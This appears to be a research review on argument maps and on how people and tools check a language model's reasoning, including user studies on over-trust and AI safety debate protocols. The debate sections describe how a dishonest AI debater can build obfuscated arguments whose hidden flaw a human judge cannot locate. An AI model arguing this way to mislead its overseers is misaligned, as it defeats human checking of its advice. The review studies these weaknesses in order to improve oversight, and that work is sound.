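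In the third experiment, 136 students read a text about the US Supreme Court and the right to bear arms. One group then copied 12 statements from it into blank boxes on an unfinished map, another copied them into blank lines in an unfinished outline, and a third summarized the text on a blank page. On the memory test afterward, the map group averaged 9.4 out of 24, the outline group 7.8 and the summary group 4.8. The map and outline groups both beat the summary group but did not differ significantly from each other. As in the eight-week trial, organizing the statements into levels seems to have mattered more than putting them in boxes.

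This exercise is only a small part of drawing a map. The researchers had already decided the structure, and students had to find the sentence that fitted each gap. They didn't have to choose the conclusion, supply missing premises or decide whether two reasons were linked. With the memo, this work exposed the unstated assumption about cost. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether drawing a map from scratch helps people judge an argument.

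None of the three experiments tested whether students could judge the argument's quality. They measured what students remembered and, in one case, whether students knew which side a statement was on. *Effectiveness of computer-assisted argument mapping for comprehension, recall, and retention* (2018) has a similar focus, as its title suggests. It studied 120 Iranian students of English who built and read maps on a computer or on paper. A person can remember every premise of a bad argument and still find it convincing. Memory is also the least useful of these outcomes for the official, who can reread the memo at any time.

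### Groups and professionals

Intelligence analysts are more like the people who would audit an AI's advice in a ministry than first-year students are, because they write reasoned reports on uncertain questions for people who have to act. The SWARM project at the University of Melbourne built an online platform where groups of analysts reason together and draft a report, using a structured technique called Contending Analyses. *Improving analytic reasoning via crowdsourcing and structured analytic techniques* (van Gelder, Kruger and colleagues, 2020) describes a large study of whether professional analysts wrote better-reasoned reports on the platform than with their organizations' usual methods and tools.

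The design is realistic, but the platform introduces a crowd of colleagues, a new way of drafting and a structured technique all at once, so better reports would not be evidence for argument maps in particular. A well-reasoned report can also reach a false conclusion, just as the memo's argument could be good and B still be false. To show that analysts reach better conclusions, researchers would need questions whose answers they could eventually check.

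In *The role of narrative in collaborative reasoning and intelligence analysis*, Saletta, Kruger and colleagues examined the role of narrative in how two teams of analysts reasoned during an exercise on an online platform. Stories are hard to represent in an argument map because their force often comes from the order of events and how they connect. However, a case study of two teams can't show whether analysts who think in stories judge evidence better or worse than those who use argument maps.

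The BARD trials, in which teams with software outscored people working alone, also tested a package, and one built on Bayesian networks.

Another technique from intelligence work is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst makes a table with possible explanations along the top and evidence down the side, marks which evidence is inconsistent with which explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. Suppose repeat incidents fall after the government adopts the reporting rule. An official could compare the explanation that the agency got developers to fix their faults with the explanation that developers feared lawsuits. Evidence that fits both, such as the fall itself, doesn't help the official choose between them. The table is meant to stop analysts from settling too early on one explanation, while an argument map lays out the support for one conclusion.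 A trial of the table would therefore be weak evidence about maps.

In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system such as a railway signal is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers often draw it as a diagram similar to an argument map, with the main safety claim at the top. Industry has long used these diagrams, but that doesn't show that they improve anyone's judgment, because companies that have to write safety cases usually also face stricter standards, more testing and a regulator who reads the result, any of which could prevent accidents.

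A more direct test would be to take a safety argument with known flaws, show it to some reviewers as a diagram and to others as prose, and count the flaws each group finds in the same amount of time. Researchers would also have to count false alarms, because a method that made reviewers suspicious of everything would also lead them to find more flaws. The same design would work for policy memos.

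### One memo and no training

The classroom gains, whatever their true size, came from people who took a 12-week course and had a tutor to comment on their first attempts. The official with the memo on incident reporting has had neither. In the first of three experiments by Dwyer and colleagues, students who were simply given a map did no better on a comprehension test than students who read the text.

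There is still a reason to write out the memo's structure that doesn't depend on these trials. Doing so exposed the missing premise about the size of the fall, and the official didn't have to become a better reasoner to find it. The trials don't settle whether an untrained person would notice more such gaps by mapping the memo than by spending the same half hour rereading it with a pencil.

Outlines have done about as well as maps where researchers have compared them, so the official may as well use an indented list, which needs no software and is quick to correct. It makes sense to write the list before looking at any map the model provides, because a finished map removes the work of deciding what supports what. The official could then show the list to a colleague who has also read the memo. Feedback was a large part of every course that produced big gains, and a colleague who disagrees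 about where a premise belongs can provide it in place of a tutor.

For a government that expects to receive fifty such memos, however, an advantage of about half a standard deviation would be worth a semester's training for the one or two officials who will read them all, even if good teaching is responsible for most of it. The training should probably use real memos, some with known mistakes, so that the officials practice finding errors as well as drawing diagrams. A separate question is whether a diagram helps when the reasons come from a fluent model that may be wrong, and researchers have begun to test this with AI-written rationales.

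## Can an argument be checked one step at a time?

Once the official has written the memo out as an indented list, several people can share the checking. An economist could judge whether a fall of a fifth is worth the cost, and someone who has worked at a regulator could judge whether U, C and F really support B. Neither would have to read the rest. Sharing the work saves little time on a five-sentence memo, but a model can just as easily write two hundred pages of reasons, which is more than anyone can hold in mind.

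Dividing the work depends on the assumption that a bad argument has at least one step that looks bad to a person who sees only that step. This could fail because a step looks fine without the context that would undermine it, or because nobody can tell which step is wrong, however much context they have.

### Judges who saw one step each

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), William Saunders and colleagues at the research organization Ought tested this assumption with film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Each claim had to be clearly true or clearly false, with a probability of at least 90% either way. The expert then built a case for the claim from a few subclaims, each with short supporting quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against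 the steps. Judges who hadn't read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the quotations or assuming the subclaims were true.

The analysis covered 2,722 judgments and 49 of these argument trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Ought combined the judgments using a "weakest link" rule, under which an argument passes only if every step passes. This rule suits linked premises like C and F, but not separate reasons such as the public's right to know.

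To decide whether a step passed, the researchers had to choose how much weight to give the most sceptical judges and how high a rating to require. The results depended heavily on these choices.

| What the judges saw | Settings | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the claim | Best fit | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Claim and quotations | Best fit | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| Two levels, with subclaims | Best fit | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
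| Two levels, with subclaims | 25th percentile of judgments above 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Two levels, with subclaims | Median judgment above 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With two levels and the best settings, the rule accepted 11 claims, 10 of which were true, so its precision (the share of accepted claims that were true) was about 91%. It rejected the other 14 true claims, so its recall (the share of true claims it accepted) was only about 42%. The rule was so strict because a tree failed if almost any one of its roughly 32 judgments fell below 23%.

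Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance, with a median answer of 50% for both true and false claims, so judges in the other conditions must have learned something from the arguments. How much they learned is uncertain, because the researchers chose the best settings after seeing the data. The same fitting produced an accuracy of 0.55 even when the judges had no basis for an answer, and rejecting every claim would have scored 0.51. Ought also says that the results don't show whether two levels worked better than one.

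A more direct test of the assumption is to count the false claims whose trees had a visibly bad step. In nine of the 25 trees for false claims, at least about a quarter of the judges rated some step below 25%, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims. A bad step is therefore evidence that a claim is false, but most of the false claims had no bad step by this standard.

Ought examined nine false claims that passed under the 25th-percentile setting. Judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of them, and eight had an individual step that was too complex. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasized the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic treatment of history,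 which was consistent with the subclaims. Even applying the Rabbit Rule would not reveal this gap, because every term in the claim appears somewhere in the subclaims.

Another false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature adults. The evidence that they were adults was scattered across the review, and no short quotation contained it. Similarly, if the memo were long, a judge who saw only the step from U, C and F to B could miss an annex with a forecast of three times as many AI systems.

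Some of these failures came from the design of the experiment. Critics could reply only with quotations, whereas an official could write "This doesn't show what the reviewer was excited about". The judges also disagreed widely about the same steps, which suggests that the task wasn't clear to them. On the other hand, Ought's own staff wrote the claims and the trees, and they chose claims that a small tree could support, which is rarely possible with policy advice.

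### Showing each step with its premises

A judge checking one step of an argument can miss the context if shown too little, but may be distracted by irrelevant steps if shown everything. A compromise is to show each step with only the earlier steps it depends on. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a language model's solutions to math problems. It defines a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify the step, but would not be enough if any of them were removed.

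Suppose the model adds an estimate to the memo:

1. There are 200 repeat incidents a year.
2. Each costs about £1 million.
3. A fall of a fifth would prevent 60 incidents a year.
4. The rule would therefore save £60 million a year.

Step 3's only premise is step 1, and step 4's premises are steps 2 and 3. Step 3 is wrong, because a fifth of 200 is 40. Step 4 multiplies correctly but uses the wrong number from step 3. Mukherjee and colleagues call step 4 an accumulation error, meaning a step that is valid in itself but has a false premise. Because step 4's only fault is its premise, the official only needs to correct step 3 and redo the multiplication.

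The algorithm first has a model list the premises of every step. The model then checks each step's arithmetic in isolation and its logic against the listed premises. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and their premises. If a step passed both checks but has a faulty premise, the program marks it as an accumulation error.

This method identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately than a model that read the whole solution up to each step. The gain was largest for accumulation errors. On incorrect solutions to grade-school problems, OpenAI's GPT-4o recognized 13% of accumulation errors when it read everything and 45% with the new method, while its score on other errors rose only from 48% to 55%. This makes sense because the model no longer has to notice that an earlier mistake has spread. The program works that out from the links, and an official can do the same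 with a map by crossing out a false box and following the lines upward.

The method also raised more false alarms. On correct solutions to competition problems, the share of steps that Llama 3.1 70B judged correctly fell from 96% to 78%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did worse overall on competition problems with the method than without it. The researchers used another model, o1-preview, to decide which steps were really wrong. When they checked 71 of its error labels by hand, they disagreed with five.

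### Longer chains and other subjects

Following the links becomes more useful as the reasoning gets longer. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that checks each step using only earlier claims that have passed. If a step seems 80% likely to follow, the program keeps it as a premise in about 80% of its simulated runs. On artificial proofs of up to 50 steps, the method scored at least 89% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. Other methods scored between 30% and 40% on the long proofs. But on PRMBench, a set of more natural mathematical solutions, a model that read the whole chain did as well or better. The paper's explanation is that errors spread less in natural data. On cooking recipes with a missing ingredient or action, the method scored 63% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 53% for the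 model that read everything.

Recipes have fixed rules, so they are still very different from the memo. Law and medicine are more similar to it. In *VeriCoT*, Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) had a model translate each step of its reasoning into formal logic, and a separate program checked whether the step followed. If it didn't, the model looked for a missing premise in the documents or in common sense. For example, to get from "Charlie was born in 2005" to "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023", it supplied the rule that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.

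Only 15% of the chains about tax law and 25% of those about biomedicine passed at every step. Chains that passed gave the right answer 87% of the time in tax law and 84% in biomedicine, compared with 80% and 81% for all chains. These figures imply that the chains that failed were still right about 79% and 80% of the time. A pass was therefore a modest reason to trust an answer, while a fail was hardly a reason to doubt it. The memo would pass only if the model supplied a premise strong enough to guarantee B, and such a premise would be hard to believe.

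These experiments mostly used models that are now old. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Fu and Wu (2026) tested two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions that require several facts in sequence. When given the steps, both models linked them almost perfectly, with F1 scores of about 0.99. When they also had to break the question into steps themselves, they recovered 81% and 89% of the correct links. Mistakes in the links also made later estimates of confidence less reliable. *DAG-Math* (2025) offers the opinion that the best models now fail more in the higher-level structure of a solution than in single steps. If so, checking steps separately will catch a shrinking share of their mistakes.

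A chain can also pass every check of this kind and still start from a false claim. You and colleagues take the starting claims as given, so the official can't use their method to find out whether U is true. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) combines a tree of premises with a search for outside evidence on each factual step, which is closer to what an auditor needs.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

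In Ought's film reviews, anyone who had read the whole review could have pointed out the mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a worse case, in which an argument is wrong and neither its author nor a critic can say where.

Debate is a proposal for supervising AI on questions that are too hard for the human judge. Two models argue for different answers, breaking their arguments into smaller claims. The debate then moves to one of these claims, and so on until it reaches something the judge can decide. Barnes and Christiano tested this on physics problems, with human debaters in place of the models. They found that a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false, but could say only that each step had a small chance of being the faulty one. They call this kind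 of argument an obfuscated argument.

Suppose an argument needs ten independent steps, each 95% likely to be sound. The probability that all ten are sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A judge who sees any one step is right to think it is probably sound, and the weakest-link rule would pass the argument, even though it has about a 40% chance of containing a flaw. If exactly one step is faulty, a judge who checks one at random has a one in ten chance of finding it, or one in a thousand if the argument has a thousand steps.

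Barnes and Christiano give an example from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a very large number that nobody has factored, but a quick test shows that it is the product of smaller primes. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false. If the honest debater could reliably say which, even as the dishonest debater kept dividing the range, they would in effect be factoring the number.

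A judge can't reject every argument that is long and depends on all its steps, because many honest arguments are like that too. Two honest arguments from the physics debates had about 30 claims each, with less than half of the argument written out. Checking individual steps does little to distinguish an honest argument from an obfuscated one, because almost all the steps in an obfuscated argument are correct too. Asking whether the debater really reached the conclusion by the stated route doesn't help either, because experts often rely on intuition built up over many problems and have to construct a different argument for a layperson.

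An honest debater might still persuade the judge that any flaw in the argument would be easy to find, so the opponent's failure to find one is evidence for the argument. This could work for RSA-2048, because the judge can learn that proving the test correct is much easier than factoring the number. In physics, the expert may know only from experience that one approach is cleaner than another, which is hard to demonstrate in a debate.

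Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust two kinds of argument without such help: those small enough that checking would find even a single flaw, and those robust enough to survive unless they contain many flaws. They think many important decisions can't rely on either kind. Their evidence is a set of worked examples from human debates, and they didn't measure how often other experts would fail to find the flaws. Their conclusion is still a good reason to prefer a short memo. The official can check every premise and both inferences in its five sentences, but a spot check of a two-hundred-page report could easily miss the one step that matters.

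### A critic who only has to give probabilities

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a 2025 plan from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution in which the critic can win without finding the flaw in the argument.

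In a debate between two models, the prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and the estimator estimates the probability that they are true, separately and in combination. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it disputes and states whether that estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves to that subclaim. The prover gains points if the estimator's figures in the next round differ from the earlier estimate in the direction it stated, and loses points if they differ in the other direction. In the last round, human judgment replaces the estimator's figures.

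Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true while also reporting that exactly one is false, so the conclusion fails. To score points, the prover has to show that one of the 90% figures is wrong. The subclaim it picks will probably be true, so the estimate was only 10 percentage points too low. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. The prover gains almost nothing, whereas in the older kind of debate it would probably have won because the critic couldn't name the false subclaim.

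Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can match a dishonest prover on average without vastly more computation. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but this result further assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is stable.

Stability limits how much small doubts about the subclaims can add up. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρ × ε probability of changing when each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, however the errors are correlated. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10. In the worst case, exactly one step is wrong every time and each step is equally likely to be that one, so each has a 1/10 chance of being wrong but the conclusion always fails.

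Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast this kind of precise dependence with a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies are favourable, the majority disappears only when a quarter of them are flawed. Each favourable study then has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 with three hundred studies, whereas a chain of three hundred necessary steps would have a ρ of 300.

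The memo's recommendation needs five premises: U, C, F and the two that the official supplied. If losing any one of them would defeat it, ρ is 5. Suppose the minister also thinks the public's right to know is reason enough for the rule. The recommendation then fails only if that reason fails as well, and ρ drops to 1. By adding a reason like this, the official can make an argument more robust without making any single step more certain.

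An honest prover with an unstable argument may lose even though the argument is correct. The protocol has to allow this, because it can't distinguish correct unstable arguments from incorrect ones. Mathematical proofs are an example, since one wrong line can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could submit formal proofs of the mathematical subclaims for a computer to check, and use the debate for claims that depend on uncertain evidence.

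The computation required also restricts the form of the debate. The paper's bound on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so in practice the prover would have to divide its argument into a few pieces at a time. The honest prover's guaranteed reward shrinks quickly as the debate gets deeper. Three levels down, it is 1/256 of a point when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10, which gives a model very little to learn from.

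The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later became authors found and fixed the error. Under the corrected theorem, honest answers are rewarded on average, but the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. The theorem also assumes that human judgment in the last round is correct. Nobody has yet shown which realistic arguments are stable, or whether another protocol could work without stability.

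It is also unclear whether models can learn to play these roles. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on questions about long passages. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its prover hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate with a larger model, the prover's subclaims drifted away from the claims they were meant to support. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the way models learn, and say the result doesn't refute the theory. The result is weak evidence either way, because models this small struggle to break up an argument at all. The debates were also shallow, and the experiment included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so it didn't test the problem the protocol is meant to solve.

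## Do people catch more AI errors when the reasoning is drawn as a map?

An official who asks a model for a memo could also ask it to map its argument. Students in mapping courses got better at judging arguments, but they drew the maps themselves and practised for months. The official would read a finished map from the same model that wrote the memo. If the memo is wrong, the map might help the official find the faulty step, or it might make a bad argument look more careful than it is.

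### Puzzles with written or drawn reasons

Graphionale is a program that presents a model's rationale as an interactive argument map. The boxes hold short phrases, coloured lines show support and objection, and readers can open a branch or hover over a box to see the full sentence. *GRAPHIONALE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared these maps with text in an online experiment with 204 people in the United States.

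About half the participants solved verbal puzzles, such as putting seven objects in order from a list of clues. The others solved visual puzzles, in which they chose the panel that completed a pattern. Within each group, the researchers randomly assigned people to read rationales as text or as graphs. Each person answered 15 questions. After each answer, they read a rationale and could change their answer. Five of the 15 rationales supported a wrong answer.

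| Effect of graphs compared with text | Verbal puzzles | Visual puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Over-trust (following a wrong rationale) | −14 points | No significant change |
| Error correction (giving the right answer despite a wrong rationale) | +13 points | −23 points |
| Rejecting a correct rationale | No significant change | +19 points |
| Satisfaction, on a 7-point scale | −0.76 | +0.74 |
| Mental effort, on a 7-point scale | +0.53 | +0.94 |

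The gains on verbal puzzles came mainly from the hard questions, where graphs cut over-trust by 20 points and raised error correction by 18. Each person saw four wrong rationales on hard questions, so graph readers followed nearly one fewer on average. Wang and colleagues conclude that graphs help only when the reasoning is demanding enough. That is plausible, but each person saw just one wrong rationale on an easy question, so the experiment could easily have missed a benefit there. When correct rationales are included, graph readers made the right call on hard verbal questions only 6 points more often, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.064).

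On visual puzzles, the graphs described shapes and patterns in words, and readers had to match the descriptions to the pictures. They also spent less time on each question with graphs (28 seconds) than with text (37 seconds). Wang and colleagues suggest that the graphs gave people a false sense of understanding, which made flawed reasoning seem credible. This explanation only partly fits the results, because graph readers also rejected more of the correct rationales.

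In both cases, people preferred the format that worked less well for them. Verbal puzzlers found the graphs less satisfying and harder to use, and some said they lost confidence in the AI after the graph revealed a mistake. Visual puzzlers found the graphs more engaging and helpful. A ministry that asked its officials which format they liked could therefore choose the wrong one.

The benefit may also depend on how much the reader enjoys hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Participants rated themselves on this trait before the experiment. On verbal puzzles, graphs reduced over-trust by about 20 points among people in the upper half and made no reliable difference in the lower half. Someone who audits memos for a living is probably in the upper half, so graphs may help them. However, across both kinds of puzzle, the more people enjoyed thinking, the more the graphs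 also led them to reject correct rationales, so some of the improvement may come from general suspicion.

Two coders had also checked the quality of 180 maps generated by GPT-5.4, 120 for correct answers and 60 for wrong ones. Only five had structural faults, in each case too many links, but the researchers had already revised the prompt to fix problems the coders found. Among the maps for correct answers, 13% had redundant steps and 8% made claims about an image that nobody could reliably verify. Half the maps for wrong answers drew a false conclusion from sound evidence, 43% included false evidence, and 17% left out a necessary constraint. These three faults almost never appeared in maps for correct answers, so a careful reader could use them to spot wrong answers.

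The errors may have been unusually easy to spot, however, because the researchers picked each wrong answer at random and had the model argue for it. A model's own mistakes usually have some plausible reason behind them, so a map of one would probably look more convincing.

### How much of the benefit comes from drawing?

Graphionale first builds an argument map, then uses it to produce both a graph and a text with headings and bullet points. The comparison is clean because the two groups got the same claims and differed only in whether they saw them drawn. But the text readers also got reasoning that the program had already split into separate claims and put in order, so the experiment can't show whether breaking an argument into parts helps people more than reading the model's raw text. If it does, both groups had that benefit, and the official could get it from an indented list.

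An experiment with school mathematics gives some support to this possibility. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 125 American undergraduates each checked ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error. Students who marked a solution as wrong also had to identify the faulty step. One group read plain text. Another read interactive text, which showed one step at a time beside a summary of the problem, with each quantity in its own colour. The other two groups had similar aids, but one saw the steps as simple computer code and the other as a graph of linked quantities.

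| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The graph did best, 12 points ahead of plain text, but interactive text was also 7 points ahead. The 5-point difference between the graph and interactive text is the study's closest measure of the effect of drawing, and it wasn't statistically significant. The differences in time between any two formats weren't significant either.

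The scores in the first column are hard to interpret because a student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90%, better than the average in any group. The students who used the graph might have been better at spotting errors or just more suspicious. Identifying the faulty step is better evidence, since students can't locate a mistake through suspicion alone. Interactive text accounted for 13 points of the graph's 19-point advantage on that measure.

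Zhou and colleagues report the same overall test result for accuracy, for finding the faulty step and for time (H = 13.12, p = 0.004). Three measures would hardly ever produce identical figures, so at least two are probably copying errors. The comparisons between pairs of formats have their own figures, so the advantage of interactive formats over plain text may well remain after a correction.

### Longer reasoning with the errors marked

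The mathematics solutions had only four to seven steps, but a model's reasoning can have more than a hundred. *When the Chain Breaks* presents ReasonDiag, a program for finding errors in reasoning that long. It links each checkable sentence to its premises, searches the web for evidence on factual claims and uses a logic program to test whether each conclusion follows. The reader sees a diagram with suspected errors in red and lines to the later steps that depend on them.

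The researchers tested error detection on 13 reasoning texts with 1,171 checkable sentences. On average it caught 80% of the errors in a text, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt caught 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. The researchers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer errors because they thought people could dismiss a false alarm more easily than search the whole text. About 44% of the false alarms occurred because the program wrongly flagged an early step and then flagged the steps that relied on it. A reader who traces these back to the first mistaken flag can dismiss them together.

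False alarms would be a bigger problem with policy advice, because the logic program treats any unstated assumption as an error and nearly every step in ordinary policy writing has one. An official who saw nearly every step marked red would soon start ignoring the marks.

Sixteen people then used ReasonDiag on two examples and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. One, a mathematics student, traced a wrong answer back to a subtraction in which the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. Another noticed that a model had written that it wasn't sure of a baseball statistic and later treated it as established. An official would want to know if the memo's claim about compliance, C, had also started as a guess. But no comparison group read the same examples as plain text, so these interviews can't show that the diagram helped anyone find more errors.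 Participants also complained that they couldn't follow the connections once many lines crossed.

### Explanations that look right

If any explanation makes a wrong answer more persuasive, people might catch fewer errors with a graph or text than with the answer alone. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using questions from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants were high-school graduates who knew the basics of the subjects but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each saw eight AI answers, four of them wrong, in one of five formats.

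| What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer with a case for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer with the reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer with a summary of the reasoning text | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer with a case for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, reasoning texts raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points without changing over-trust, so the figures don't support their conclusion that these texts make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. They concluded the same about one-sided explanations, which did raise over-trust, but only by 4 points. The format with arguments on both sides did best, cutting over-trust by 7 points while people still accepted more right answers. With 25 people per format, each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so differences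 of this size could easily be chance.

Other research on one-sided explanations has similar results. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarizes a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources they could check reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. So it would make sense for the official to ask the model for the best case against the rule and a source for each premise, whatever format the memo takes.

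The evidence is stronger that an explanation's style affects how closely people check it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one explanation of a model's moral judgment about a picture and a short text. They left some explanations intact and damaged others by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Readers noticed 69% of the contradictions and 66% of the invented details but only 39% of the missing steps. About 16% of those who read an intact explanation thought it contained an error.

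Confident wording, with phrases like "without doubt", lowered the share of people who reported an error from 47% to 41%. It did not change how much they said they trusted the model or agreed with it. People who missed an error trusted the model about as much as people whose explanation contained no errors.

The finding about omissions is the most worrying for the memo, because its main faults are two missing premises, one about the size of the fall and one about cost. Some of Park and colleagues' readers may have noticed a gap but thought the missing step too obvious to mention, and an official could make the same assumption about cost. Drawing a map exposed both gaps, but reading a finished one might not. If the model left cost out of the memo, it could easily leave it out of the map too, and nothing in the diagram would look out of place. Zhou and colleagues included missing steps among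 their planted errors, but no format had a significant advantage on any single type of error.

The official could ask another model to look for gaps, but the wording of the request matters. When Park and colleagues asked a model about errors in general, it found 31% of the omissions. When they asked specifically about omissions, it found 90% but also reported errors in half of the sound explanations.

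### From puzzles to a policy memo

In a verbal puzzle, the question contains everything needed to check the answer. If a box in the graph contains the claim that the third object is a book, the reader can check it against the clues. An official can't check C this way, because the memo contains no evidence about whether developers would comply. A map shows what depends on C, which helps the official decide whether to investigate it, but it doesn't show whether C is true.

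The puzzle results are therefore more relevant to the memo's inferences than to its premises. They are least relevant to the judgment that a fall of a fifth is worth the cost, since Wang and colleagues acknowledge that trade-offs between values don't break down into discrete steps like those in their puzzles. A five-sentence memo is easy to follow without a diagram, so a graph probably wouldn't help much more than a list. A graph might help more with a long report, where the official could lose track of which claims depend on which, provided the graph didn't become as cluttered as ReasonDiag's.

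Researchers have built tools for questions without an answer key but have hardly tested whether these tools improve people's judgment. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) notes that studies of reliance on language models mostly use objective questions, and offers a way to explore a model's reasoning about personal decisions. Wang and colleagues class its evaluation as a small usability study. *Guided Sensemaking* (Bhatia, Parent and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that turns open-ended group discussions into argument graphs, but leaves a thorough evaluation to future work. Park and colleagues came closest to such a test by studying moral judgments, on which people can reasonably disagree, but they tested only text, not maps.

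Their method does show how to run an experiment without an answer key, because researchers need to know only whether the memo's reasoning has a particular flaw, not whether a reporting rule would work. They could collect mistakes that models have made in policy memos, including omissions, and have experts confirm them. Half the memos should be sound, so that readers can't do well by distrusting everything. One group would read the original memo, another an indented list of its claims, and a third a graph of the same claims. Readers in a fourth group would get the original memo and list its claims themselves. All four groups should have the same amount of time. The model that wrote the memo should also produce the list and the graph, so that the list and graph can repeat its omissions.

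The researchers should count the flaws that readers find and also measure whether the flaws affect what readers recommend. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) took a similar measurement. It had 77 people complete three tasks with a chatbot whose answers contained planted misinformation, and measured how much the misinformation influenced their final work.

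The experiment would have to be large. Suppose 40% of people reading the original memo notice the flaw, about the rate for omissions in Park and colleagues' study, and a graph raises that to 54%. If each person reads one flawed memo, researchers would need about 200 people per group, or 800 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few ministries could spare that many officials, but fewer would be needed if each read several memos.

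## How well can models map an argument that someone else wrote?

Few officials could map a two-hundred-page report by hand, but they could ask a model to do it. Coders found few structural faults in Graphionale's maps, but the model was mapping reasons it had produced itself. Mapping a text by someone else, whether a civil servant, a lobbying group or another model, is harder because authors leave things out and the mapper has to work out what they meant. An accurate map has to match the text, because if it improves on the text, the official will audit an argument that the author never made.

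### Four tasks and their scores

Computer scientists call this argument mining. It involves finding the claims, labelling their roles, linking them, and supplying the premises that the author left unstated. Researchers usually score the first three tasks by comparing the model's map with one that people drew. Precision is the share of the model's claims that also appear in the human map, recall is the share of the human map's claims that the model found, and F1 combines the two.

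Suppose the official's map of the memo has five claims (U, C, F, B and the recommendation), and a model splits F into "The agency would press developers" and "Developers would fix the faults". Four of the model's six claims match the official's, so its precision is 67%, its recall 80% and its F1 73%. The official drew four links and the model drew five, of which three match, for a link F1 of 67%. But the model's map is no worse than the official's, because there are good reasons to split F.

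Objections are much rarer than supporting reasons in most texts, so a model that labelled every link "support" would usually be right. Researchers therefore often score labels with macro F1, which calculates F1 for each label and averages the results with equal weight. Unstated premises are the hardest to score because the text contains nothing to compare them with, so researchers may ask people to rate them.

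All these scores depend on the human map, and people often map the same argument differently. For *A School Student Essay Corpus for Analyzing Interactions of Argumentative Structure* (2024), three annotators marked up the same essays. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, they reached 0.81 for the claims but only 0.58 for the links, partly because disagreements about claims carry over to the links between them. *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016) reports agreement of 0.77 for the claims in the student essays that researchers often use to test mappers.

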